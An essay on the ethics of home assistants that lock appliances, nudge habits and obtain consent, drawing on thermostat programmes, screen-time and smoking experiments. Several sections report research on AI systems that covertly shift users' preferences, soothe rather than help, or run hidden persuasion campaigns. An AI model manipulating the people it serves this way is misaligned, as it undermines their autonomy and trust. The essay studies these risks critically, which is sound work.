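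By August 2026, Xcel Energy's enrolment page told customers they could "opt out of any event, any time", for the same payments in Colorado. That wording leaves out the exception for emergencies that applied in 2022. Google, whose Nest thermostats joined the programme that year, also told Xcel customers that they would "always remain in control", although it warned of "critical" events at any hour. These are advertisements, not contracts, so they don't settle whether Xcel has given up the power to lock a thermostat. On a hot day in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) publicly asked customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher. Such a request saves energy less reliably than a lock, but it leaves the decision to the people in the house.

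Even without a lock, users can face a penalty for overriding the system. In 2019, South Dakota's regulator asked why customers should get a rebate if they could opt out. In Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), the company answered that it tracked opt-outs and could remove customers who abused them. Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019) adds that customers who left within twelve months would lose the $75 they had received for joining. Someone who discovers the lock on the first hot day would therefore have to give up that money to leave.

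### Locks that protect other people

Xcel's lock was meant to protect everyone on the grid. The best-established lock of this kind is the alcohol ignition interlock, which courts in many countries order for people convicted of drunk driving. The driver blows into a tube, and the car won't start if the device measures too much alcohol. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder et al., 2011) reviewed 15 studies. While the device was in the car, re-arrest rates for drunk driving were a median of 67% lower than in comparison groups. The difference disappeared after the device was removed.

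So the interlock stops people from driving drunk without reforming them. That is enough for a device meant to protect other road users, but it would be disappointing in one meant to teach better habits.

Several things make the interlock easy to defend. Drunk driving kills people who had no say in it, and the driver has usually had a court hearing. The device measures alcohol, which is closely tied to the impairment that makes the driving dangerous, and it leaves the driver free to walk or take a bus. It may require another breath test during a journey, but if the driver fails, it sounds an alarm or records the result and leaves the engine running, because cutting the engine on a motorway would usually be more dangerous than letting the driver continue.

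A household lock will rarely meet all of these conditions. A lock on Maria's television meets none of them, since she has not been convicted of a crime and the only risk is that she will be tired.

### The car that wouldn't start without a seat belt

In the 1970s, American regulators tried a seat belt interlock for the driver's own good. Most new cars of the 1974 model year wouldn't start unless the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. More drivers wore belts, but the public hated the system. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and a broken interlock could leave the driver stranded. In October 1974, Congress prohibited regulators from requiring the interlock or a warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds.

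People can come to accept some paternalism about seat belts. US states began making belts compulsory ten years after the interlock, starting with New York, and most drivers now put up with it. The rule was much the same in both cases. One difference is that a driver who has to get away from a fire can break a belt law and risk a fine, whereas the interlock wouldn't let her start the car until she had fastened the belt and the sensor had registered it. The interlock could also stop a car from starting because there were groceries on the passenger seat.

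The episode is weak evidence about whether such locks are ethical, because unpopular measures can be right and attitudes to seat belts had changed by 1984. But it suggests that people judge a lock partly by its mistakes. Someone who accepts the aim may still resent a lock that mistakes a shopping bag for a passenger.

### Setting a lock for yourself

Suppose Maria sets the lock herself. On Sunday afternoon, she tells the assistant to turn off the television at midnight before every early shift and to ignore her if she asks to turn it back on. She makes that request at 12:05 on Thursday morning.

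Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he does beg, they follow his original order, and almost everyone thinks they were right to do so.

The main reason to follow Maria's Sunday instruction is that she predicted exactly what she would say on Thursday. If the assistant gave in whenever she asked, the lock would be useless, and she would have no way of getting something she wanted and had thought about. She also wouldn't feel the effects of the late night until Friday, when the alarm goes off at 5:45, and by then she will probably agree with her Sunday instruction.

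But Maria has to face the blank screen on Thursday, and a person's earlier judgement isn't necessarily wiser. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed women who ask their doctors before childbirth to withhold anaesthetic, even if they beg for it later. A woman in labour knows something about the pain that she didn't know when she made the plan, so a doctor who refused her would be siding with her less informed self. When Maria, a nurse, made her plan on Sunday, she may likewise not have allowed for bad days when she would need an hour to herself.

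It is also unclear how anyone can bind herself at all. If Jonas promises Maria to do the dishes, she can release him from the promise. If she makes a promise to herself, she can release herself, so she seems to be free whenever she likes. Thomas Hobbes made this point about kings in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". Maria gets round the problem by involving an assistant, as Ulysses did by involving his crew. That makes the lock effective, but the assistant still needs a way to decide whether to follow Maria's earlier instruction or her later request to undo it.

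Neither self seems to have authority in general, so it is more useful to ask what has changed since Sunday. If the only change is that the episode ended on a cliffhanger, the assistant has good reason to keep to Maria's instruction, because she foresaw that sort of thing. But if the hospital has cancelled her shift, the reason for the lock has gone, and enforcing it would serve neither self.

It is harder to decide whether to keep a lock in place when the user's values have changed since she asked for it. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals as he gets older, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, she may well feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man. But the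 older man could have learned something, and he is the one living with the decision. People are much more likely to change their values over ten years than over a few days, so a long lock needs much more justification than a short one.

None of this fits the Colorado case well. Xcel's customers also agreed in advance to a restriction they later disliked, but they did it for $100, not because they distrusted their future selves. If Xcel was entitled to hold them to the agreement, it was because they had taken the money and other people relied on the grid. The company can't also claim that it was helping them keep their own resolutions.

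### Whether people want such locks

Many people do seem to want them, at least for their phones. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The 2020 experiment focused on six tempting uses of the phone: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

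The researchers let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app. When someone reached a limit, the phone blocked the app, and in most cases the person couldn't override the block immediately. Some could get more time that day, but only after a delay. Changes to the limits took effect the next day.

Over 12 weeks, people with access to the limits used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a 16% cut. Setting limits was optional and unrewarded, but 78% set limits that restricted them and kept using them through the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access.

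People randomly assigned to a separate treatment earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less during the three weeks of payments and still used them 12 minutes a day less in the last three weeks of tracking. While the payments lasted, they reduced use more than the locks did. An assistant that offered Maria a bonus for going to bed might therefore work better than one that turned off her television, though someone would have to fund the bonus.

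The participants weren't typical of the public, because they had volunteered and the surveys had walked them through choosing limits that matched their ideal screen time. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the experiment, says that merely offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect. The benefits were also modest. People with the limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones, but their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

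About 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones. According to the researchers' model, poor self-control accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use in 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes in 13%. A lock that suits the 13% would be a nuisance to the 22%. Because the control group had no limits, the experiment can't show whether a reminder at the same moment would have worked nearly as well as the block.

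Smokers were much less willing to bind themselves when they could lose money. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) ran a trial with about 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. They offered a randomly chosen group a savings account that paid no interest. After six months, account holders took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity.

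Only 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up, but the whole group that received the offer was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer had no effect on those who declined it, those who accepted became about 27 percentage points more likely to pass (3 ÷ 0.11). Those who signed up and failed the test lost their savings and were still smoking.

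Signing up doesn't always show a considered wish, either. Carrera and colleagues found in an experiment that about half of the people who accepted a contract to go to the gym more often also accepted one to go less often. Some of them must have been confused or trying to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues reply that this is less of a worry for phone limits, because people kept setting them over 12 weeks instead of agreeing once to something unfamiliar. This is a good reply, and it suggests that an assistant shouldn't treat one tap on a Sunday afternoon as proof of what Maria wants.

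### A lock that Maria could live with

The phone experiment suggests a fairly good design for her television. She could loosen or remove the lock at any time, but the change would take effect the next day, so she would have to decide about Friday night before Friday. If she wanted the television back the same night, she could have it after a wait of, say, fifteen minutes. During that wait, someone who only wants to find out what happens next in a show may give up and go to bed, but someone who can stay up because her shift was cancelled would lose only those fifteen minutes.

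Making Maria wait for the television is better than asking her why she wants it. If the assistant asked and a language model judged her answers, she would soon learn which ones work. She would also have to explain herself to a machine in her own living room, and her reason might be private.

Maria's lock should expire after a month unless she renews it, because a forgotten lock no longer reflects what anybody wants. Jonas shouldn't be able to extend it for her. He also needs to be able to watch television at midnight, so the lock may have to apply to her profile rather than to the television. She could then get round it by using his profile, but that weakness is much better than locking him out too.

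A delay gives Maria most of what she asked for on Sunday and still lets her change her mind on Thursday, though a stricter lock would stop more late nights.

### The fridge and the stove

A locked fridge for a dieter looks similar to the television lock, but it is worse in several ways. Suppose Jonas is on a diet and wants a sandwich, knowing what is in it. Keeping the fridge shut would be hard paternalism if somebody else had set the lock. Soft paternalism would apply only in unusual cases. For example, some sleeping pills can make people get up and eat without being fully awake, and a lock could reasonably stop Jonas in that state.

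If Jonas set the lock himself when he wasn't hungry, the case for it is stronger, but a fridge is the wrong thing to lock. Maria keeps her food in it too. A fridge can also contain insulin, or the juice that a person with diabetes needs quickly when her blood sugar falls. A machine that rations food could seriously harm some people with eating disorders. Jonas can get most of the benefit by putting the biscuits in a box with a timer lock, which shops already sell. The box restricts only the person who asked for it and only the food he was worried about.

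The stove is different because a fire can kill people who aren't cooking. Suppose Jonas comes home drunk at one in the morning and wants to fry an egg while Maria is asleep and there are families in the flats above. Soft paternalism gives the assistant some reason to step in, since a drunk man may not notice that he has left the gas on. Mill would also let it act to protect Maria and the neighbours, even if Jonas fully understood the risk. Stepping in can therefore be justified in principle, and the harder question is whether the benefits of a full lock outweigh its drawbacks.

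### Working through the stove lock

The assistant first has to detect that Jonas is drunk. If it relies on an unsteady walk and slurred speech, it will also flag people who are exhausted, have had a stroke or have multiple sclerosis. Suppose such a system locks a stove 10,000 times, the cook is drunk on 6,000 of those occasions, and a drunk person's late-night cooking would start a serious fire once in 2,000 times. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented, but they show what the answer depends on.

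The 10,000 locks would prevent three fires. They would also stop 4,000 sober people from cooking, along with 5,997 drunk people who would have cooked without starting a fire. If one in 50 of these fires killed somebody, the locks would prevent 0.06 deaths. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. By that measure, each lock is worth about $78, which seems well worth a lost meal.

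The lock looks less useful when compared with a milder device that turns off the burner when the pan overheats or when nobody has been in the kitchen for a few minutes. Unattended cooking is the leading cause of home cooking fires in the United States, so such a device would prevent many of them and hardly bother anyone. If it prevented two of the three, the full lock would prevent only one more, and its extra benefit would be about $26 a lock, before counting damage to property. Most people would probably pay less than that to be able to cook an egg, but they might pay more to avoid being wrongly judged drunk.

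If a drunk person's risk of starting a fire were one in 20,000, the extra benefit would be only $2.60. A company that wants to sell such a lock should therefore have good evidence of how likely drunk people are to start fires. It should also find out what people do when they can't cook, because if Jonas drives out to buy a burger instead, the lock has made the night more dangerous.

Reversibility counts in favour of locking, because Jonas can cook tomorrow but a fire can't be undone. However, a mistaken lock is easy to reverse only if the person in the kitchen can clear it. If it can be cleared only from Maria's phone, Jonas has to wake her, and someone who lives alone has nobody to wake. Mistaken locks would also affect some people more than others. The woman whose speech has been slurred since her stroke could be locked out every night despite having done nothing wrong.

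The stove's automatic cut-off should come first, for everybody. A full lock could be a reasonable addition for someone who has already had a drunken kitchen fire, or who asked for the lock when sober. It should cover only the burners and leave the microwave working, so that most mistakes do much less harm. The system should also offer a breath test, as a car interlock does, so that anyone wrongly judged to be drunk can prove they are sober and cook. It should never stop anyone from turning the stove off.

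### What should never lock

That last rule also applies to some other things in a home, most clearly to exits. In a fire, people may have only a minute or two to get out, possibly in the dark and without a phone. US building codes generally require the main way out of a house to open from inside without a key or special knowledge. There is nothing wrong with an assistant locking the front door against strangers when a girl is home alone, as in Google's patent, as long as she can open it from the inside. A lock that kept her in could kill her, and a violent partner could use one to trap someone at home.

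Anyone inside should be able to leave without convincing the assistant of anything. Having the assistant unlock the door when it detects a fire is not enough, because the sensors may miss the fire or the fire may reach the wiring first. The person may also be running from something the assistant can't recognise as an emergency, such as a man threatening them in a quiet voice. The hardest exception is a person with dementia who may wander into traffic at night.

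Emergency calls need the same protection. Phones already allow them from a locked screen. A child who has used up her screen time, or an adult who has locked away his phone for the evening, should be able to call an ambulance on any device that can make calls. Hardly anyone dials emergency services to get around a bedtime, so this exception would barely weaken the limits. The agent should also keep smoke alarms working and leave enough light to reach the door.

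Temperature is more complicated, because no single setting is safe for everyone and the harm builds up slowly. The World Health Organization suggests 18°C as a safe minimum for most people in cold weather, but old people and babies may need a warmer room. Heat that is only unpleasant for Talarico could be dangerous for someone with heart disease. A thermostat lock may still be justified in some cases. For example, a utility might hold the setting at 79°F for a few hours to avoid a blackout that would leave people with no cooling at all. But the lock should release if the room temperature, and not just the setting, goes beyond a safe limit, and the person in the room should be able to end it by saying that she feels ill.

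Utilities may prefer to exempt a list of vulnerable customers. Xcel does something similar for people who rely on medical devices, giving them 72 hours' notice before it cuts the power to prevent wildfires. But Denver7 quotes a policy advocate who says that many Coloradans won't receive the notices. A list also can't include a grandmother visiting for the weekend or a man who became ill this morning. Building the exception into every thermostat is safer, even though a few healthy people will use it to stay cool.

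If a lock depends on a remote server, nobody may be able to release it when the internet connection goes down. It should therefore open when it loses contact with the server, even if that means Maria sometimes watches an extra episode.

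## Slow changes to habits and preferences

Maria would notice at once if the assistant locked her television, but she might not notice if it switched the television off one minute earlier each night. After two months, the television would be going off an hour earlier.

Google's application on household goals is largely about this technique, which Fadell and colleagues call progressive control. A device acts at a set threshold, for example by cutting off the internet once the household has used its daily allowance. The system moves the threshold in steps until it reaches the goal. Fadell and colleagues recommend this for large changes and for very routine activities, with smaller steps for harder goals. If there is no deadline, the steps can be "virtually imperceptible", which gives the household time to get used to the change.

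One example cuts a household's internet use from seven hours a day to three, and another lowers an allowance by one minute each day. At that rate, the four-hour cut would take 240 days and remove 57% of the household's allowance.

With a deadline, the steps can start small and grow exponentially. Suppose the household allows sixty days and the total cut doubles every ten days. The household would lose two hours in the first fifty days and the other two in the last ten, or about twelve minutes a day.

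People will notice when the agent cuts off a film partway through, but they are unlikely to notice that the cut-off came a minute earlier than the day before. They may therefore complain about the interrupted film but not about the rule that sets the cut-off time.

### Agreeing to the goal but not the steps

Whether a household's agreement to a goal also covers the unnoticed steps depends on what people knew when they gave it.

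A family might read the whole schedule in January and accept it, perhaps because they once tried going straight to three hours and gave up within a week. They won't notice each step, but they chose a method that works that way. A patient makes a similar choice when she lets her doctor taper a sedative without telling her which days the dose will fall.

A second family agrees over dinner to spend less time online and accepts the app's suggestion of three hours a day, and the app then picks the schedule. This family probably expected a new rule that they would try, argue about and perhaps drop. According to theories that treat influence as manipulative when it is hidden, the app manipulates the second family but not the first.

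The second family could still object to the gradual method, even though it wanted three hours and may well get there with less discomfort, because people often find out what they think of a goal by trying it. After 120 days the family will be at five hours, which might be plenty, and further reductions might cut into the children's calls to their grandparents. An abrupt change would have forced the family to discuss this in the first week. The gradual schedule never prompts anyone to raise it, and an override is little use to people who don't know that anything has changed.

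The app could easily create such days by displaying the current limit and asking the family whether they want to continue each time the cuts add up to another half-hour. The family would get eight questions in eight months, and the daily cuts could stay just as small.

### Scoring an assistant on later satisfaction

By September the family may no longer want seven hours. If the assistant's actions caused this change in what they want, the change is called a preference shift. It makes it hard to say whether the assistant has done well, because the family now judges it by somewhat different preferences from those they had when they set it up.

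Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem formally. In a standard model of a decision-making system, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. They add a variable, θ (theta), for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action now affects both tomorrow's world and tomorrow's θ, and each θ comes with its own scores. The designer therefore has to choose which θ does the scoring:

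- **Initial preferences:** score every evening by what she wanted at the start.
- **Final preferences:** score every evening by what she wants at the end.
- **Real-time preferences:** score each evening by what she wants that evening.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its designer has trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she keeps eating badly but ends up satisfied.

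Here is a similar case with invented numbers. Maria would give a late evening with her series 5 points and an early night 2. If the assistant turned the television off early for fifty nights, she would come to like the routine, and would then give an early night 6 and a late one only 1. The two policies get these scores per evening:

| Policy | By her initial preferences | By her final preferences |
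|---|---|---|
| Leave the television alone | 5 | 5 |
| Switch it off early every night | 2 | 6 |

Maria's initial preferences favour leaving the television alone, while her final preferences favour switching it off. Judging the assistant by her final preferences rewards it for changing her, since an early night would still be worth only 2 without the change.

Under real-time scoring, whether the assistant tries to change Maria depends on how far ahead it plans. Leaving her alone earns a steady 5 points a night. Switching off earns 2 a night for the first fifty nights and 6 after that, so its total overtakes the other after 200 nights. An assistant that planned a month ahead would leave her alone, and one that planned a year ahead would try to change her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases where the change is permanent. In these cases, if the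 changed person would give higher average scores in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead always has an incentive to bring the change about.

### Why neither standard is enough

Final preferences are a poor standard for judging influence because any influence that succeeds would pass. Suppose a sponsor pays the assistant to get Maria hooked on a shopping channel, and the table has the same scores, with "shopping channel" in place of "early night". Most people would welcome the change to early nights and object to the change to the shopping channel, but no one could tell them apart from the scores alone. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, in which a new story about the same mathematics can make an influence look good or bad.

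Judging an assistant by the user's initial preferences seems safer, since an assistant that ignores later preferences has no obvious reason to alter them. But this standard can hold people to views they would have outgrown. A therapy chatbot that kept serving a patient's first-day preferences might go on encouraging the unhealthy thinking he arrived with. The standard can also make people miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate being one. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there.

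It would help a designer to know how a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgments relied on fewer features of each case in later sessions. The judgments alone don't show why this happened. A designer might want to ignore the change if people had stopped considering all the information, but the later judgments are the better guide if people had worked out what mattered to them.

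The same goes for Maria. If she sleeps better, notices that she enjoys her mornings and decides the series wasn't worth it, her new preference rests on experience. If she has simply forgotten what a free evening was like, that preference deserves less weight. One could tell her exactly what the assistant did and ask whether she is glad. Her answer would be more informative than a satisfaction score, although she would still be judging by preferences the assistant has changed.

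Some assistants might not even record that a change took place. *AdaHome* (2026) describes a home assistant that learns from past interactions which devices a user wants on or off. It gives less weight to older interactions, and frequent behaviour comes to dominate its predictions. This sensibly discounts one-off exceptions. But if a similar system also counted the evenings when it turned the television off itself, its data would soon strongly suggest that Maria likes the television off. Designers should keep the assistant's own actions out of the record of her preferences.

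### How large the incentive can be

An earlier simulation gives some idea of what a system may do when nobody penalises it for changing people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drifted in response to what a recommender showed them. One recommender optimised only for the next choice, and another planned for long-term engagement.

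The long-term planner scored higher than the short-sighted one when judged by the preferences users had at the time (7.49 against 5.71), but lower when judged by their initial preferences (−0.08 against 1.99). The planner had pushed users towards tastes that made them more predictable and therefore easier to engage.

The researchers then trained a planner that was also rewarded for serving users' initial preferences and the ones they would have developed with random recommendations. Its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21, but its score by current preferences fell to 5.28. A company that earns money from engagement would lose about 30% of that engagement, which helps explain why it might not adopt such a planner voluntarily.

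These users were software, and the researchers deliberately set up the simulation so that manipulating them would increase the reward. The result shows that ordinary training can find such a strategy when one exists, but not how often one exists in a home.

### Proposed remedies

The random recommendations in that simulation stood in for how users' tastes would have changed naturally. The idea is to let preferences change only as they would have without the system. But natural change can be bad, and an assistant that never departs from it can't help a person who is slowly becoming addicted. It is also hard to say what would be natural in Maria's living room. Without the assistant, she would still have a streaming service that starts the next episode automatically, and that service also shapes what she wants.

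Another remedy is to make the assistant plan less far ahead. This works in the bedtime example because changing Maria only becomes worthwhile after 200 nights. But Carroll and colleagues point out that some bad influence is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait, which gets a click today but reduces trust later. A system that plans only a short way ahead can't take the later harm into account. It would also be less useful to someone whose goal takes months.

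A designer could instead treat one set of preferences, such as a person's deeper motives, as the right one. Zhao and colleagues' system, which infers motives from screenshots, can also propose actions based on those motives. Twelve people rated its proposals on 35 tasks as meeting their underlying needs significantly better than the alternatives, and as equally useful in the moment. That is encouraging for a computer assistant whose user can reject a proposal. But someone still has to decide that a motive matters more than what the person says she wants, which raises the old dispute about paternalism.

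Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal is to let the assistant act only if every version of the person that could result would be at least as well off, by that version's own preferences, as if it had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it should pick one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. Switching off Maria's television fails because, by her initial preferences, she drops from 5 to 2. A hallway light that stops her tripping on the way to bed would presumably pass. The proposal protects people well, but often the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept this and suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

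Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that is too conservative, since people's preferences always change in response to the tools they use. They propose "bounded influence", which compares a person's preferences with what they would have been under a baseline such as minimal intervention. The gap must stay below a cap at every moment, and its sum over the whole period must stay within a budget.

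This matters for imperceptible steps, because a limit on each day's change would not stop them from adding up. Suppose a rule forbids moving Maria's preferred bedtime by more than five minutes in a day. The assistant could move it by one minute a day for years without breaking the rule. Kanwal and Tran describe their cap as a limit on single steps, but their formula measures the whole gap from the baseline, so a cap of sixty minutes would stop the drift after sixty days. The budget would also limit the drift, because the daily gaps add up as 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, and would exceed a budget of 3,000 on day 77.

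However, the sum counted against the budget keeps growing for as long as the gap lasts. If the assistant stopped at sixty minutes and Maria kept her new bedtime, the sum would still pass 3,000 on day 80, even if she was delighted with the change. In a home, a cap on the gap therefore seems more useful than a budget, perhaps with a rule letting the assistant start again from a new baseline once she has approved the change.

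Kanwal and Tran do not say how large either limit should be. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction, for example. For an educational system, they suggest that the comparison might be with a human tutor. More fundamentally, nobody can observe preferences directly, and asking about them can change them. The assistant could at least measure when Maria goes to bed and occasionally ask her what bedtime she would choose.

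### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best test so far of slow, hidden influence by an AI system concerns politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

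Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, which probably exaggerates it, but the gap is very large.

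The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, which was still only an estimated 0.068 among people who did hear the argument. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

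Users were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to continue using it. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that an assistant could gradually talk Maria into new values.

It is much less reassuring about appliances. The chatbot had to wait for a suitable conversation, but an assistant that controls the television has an opportunity every night. The chatbot also had to convince people, whereas an assistant that lowers the internet allowance changes what the household does whether or not anyone changes their mind. People may then come to prefer what they have got used to. Kanwal and Tran review research suggesting that acting on a choice can change later preferences, mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Many people's preferences about bedtime might be like that, though it isn't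 clear that the effect is the same when the assistant makes the choice.

The chatbot also wasn't trying to help. It argued against what people already believed, whereas a household assistant will often push in a direction the person half wants to go. Finally, a user who found the chatbot annoying could go elsewhere, but Maria can't easily do that if Jonas owns the assistant.

Open persuasion can also change what people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. If an honest conversation works that much better than hints, a designer who wants Maria to go to bed has both a practical and a moral reason to have the assistant make its case openly.

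### After the assistant is gone

Suppose the assistant has got Maria to bed by 11:10 for a year and then breaks. Critics can say that she had become dependent on it if she goes back to staying up past midnight, or that it changed her if she keeps going to bed at 11:10. Which complaint is fair depends on what she asked for. Someone who wanted to build a habit should hope that it lasts, but someone who only wanted help during a month of early shifts might be unhappy to find that she can no longer enjoy a late film.

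The evidence on whether changes last is mixed. The alcohol interlock's effect ended when the device was removed, but the paid phone users and the Filipino smokers kept some of their improvement after the interventions ended. This may be because the interlock physically prevented drink-driving, while the other two groups had to restrain themselves.

Research on learning fits that explanation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials in which 1,222 people did tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved results in the short term, but people who had used it then performed significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers and had missed out on working through difficulties.

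If self-control is also a skill that needs practice, an assistant that always turns the television off could weaken Maria's ability to do it herself. But going to bed is quite different from solving equations. Maria already knows how to press the button, but at midnight she lacks the will to do it. Liu's finding about giving up is closer to her situation than the finding about performance, since it also concerns continuing with something unpleasant. It makes the claim about self-control plausible but doesn't prove it.

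*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, distinguishes using AI from the loss of independent effort that may come with it. If the lost effort causes the harm, an assistant could avoid much of it by leaving the last step to Maria. This is another reason for the assistant to ask her after each episode instead of switching the television off.

Defenders of these tools can reply that people often give up skills and are better off for it. Hardly anyone can wake at 5:45 without an alarm clock, and nobody thinks nurses should practise doing so. If Maria doesn't have to argue with herself every night, she has more energy for her patients or for learning the piano. Arranging help in advance can also be a form of self-control, as it was when Maria set her own lock.

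This reply is convincing when the tool is cheap, reliable and under the person's own control, like the alarm clock. It is weaker if Maria needs the same ability in places without the assistant, such as a hotel room with a television. It also assumes that she can keep the tool. A company could double the subscription price once she depends on it, or she could leave Jonas and lose access to the assistant when she moves out.

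Maria could find out how dependent she is by turning the assistant off for one week in every eight. Suppose she used to go to bed at 12:10 on average, goes at 11:10 with the assistant, and goes at 11:20 in the weeks without it. She has kept 50 of the 60 minutes and could probably cancel the subscription. If she goes at 12:05 in those weeks, she has kept only 5. She might try harder than usual because she knows it is a test, so the results would slightly understate her dependence. The company that sells the assistant has no commercial reason to suggest this test, so she should be able to turn the assistant off herself.

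## Consent from the user and from others in the home

Jonas set up the assistant while Maria was at work. Suppose he had first asked her over breakfast, "Do you mind if it helps us sleep better?", and Maria, looking for her keys, had said "sure".

That answer counts as consent only if Maria knows what she is agreeing to, can understand it and weigh it up at the time, is free to refuse, agrees to something specific, and can later withdraw. A young child can't understand and weigh such a choice, so a parent usually decides, and a person with dementia may manage it in the morning but not in the evening. Maria is a competent adult, and Jonas would presumably have accepted a no. But she didn't know that "helps us sleep better" included a camera, a chart of her bedtimes and a television that switches itself off, and nobody told her how to withdraw.

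The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes most of these conditions law when a company relies on consent to use personal data. It defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, set out some of the rules behind that definition. The person should know at least which organisation is responsible for the data and why it wants the data. Withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it. Consent shouldn't count when there is a clear imbalance of power between the two sides, and consent to the use of health data must be explicit. The regulation also requires a statement or a clear affirmative action. Maria's failure to turn the television back on is neither, so a company couldn't treat it as permission to use her data.

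But the GDPR regulates data, and a simple timer could lock Maria's television every night without collecting any. Companies can also use data without consent on other legal grounds, such as needing it to fulfil a contract. And the regulation gives its rights to individuals. Seymour (2020) points out in *Re-Thinking Smartness* that this fits poorly with data that people in a shared home produce together. If one recording shows Maria and Jonas arguing on the sofa, she may want to delete it while he wants to keep it.

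### Five permissions

Even well-informed consent may not cover everything the assistant does. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an older adult who misses a dose of medication. A software agent could send another reminder, and a robot could bring the pills. Neither action establishes whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or has decided not to take the drug. Someone might agree to let a pillbox record that it stayed shut but not to let software guess why, and a person who has decided against the drug may not want a robot to bring it.

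Sensing, inferring, suggesting, acting and locking therefore each need their own permission. In Maria's case, they would look like this:

| Permission | Example | What Maria should know first |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Detect that she is on the sofa | Which sensors run, where and when, who receives the data and for how long |
| Infer | Conclude that she is tired | Which conclusions the system may draw, how often they are wrong and who sees them |
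| Suggest | Remind her of the early shift | The goal, who chose it, and how the system picks its wording and timing |
| Act | Switch off the television | Which appliances it controls, what triggers it, how to override it and who sees the overrides |
| Lock | Refuse to turn the television back on | How long the lock lasts, who can release it, and what happens in an emergency or when the internet fails |

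Agreeing to one of these doesn't imply agreeing to the ones above it. Maria might want a lock at midnight before early shifts but no monitoring, since the lock needs only a clock and her work calendar. Her father might accept sensors for a fall alarm but never want the assistant to comment on anything.

Putting the five permissions on one screen as switches, all off to begin with, would avoid most of the risk that people click yes to five separate pop-ups. Some features can't work without a particular permission, and the screen should clearly label those features. Seymour and colleagues likewise recommend that when a voice app requires data sharing as a condition of use, the platform should make that clear upfront and not present it as a choice.

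### Agreeing on the goal

Maria could know everything in the table's last column about the sensors and still misunderstand the assistant's purpose. Some researchers in persuasive technology argue that the user and the provider must agree on that purpose. They were thinking partly of workplaces, where a coaching program might serve the employee or the employer, and where staff may not feel free to say no.

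The argument seems stronger for an AI agent than for a simpler device such as a kettle, which boils water for whoever fills it. A persuasive system starts with a goal, and one that learns will keep finding new ways to reach it. Maria can't approve methods that don't exist yet, but she can approve or reject the goal that will determine which methods the system uses.

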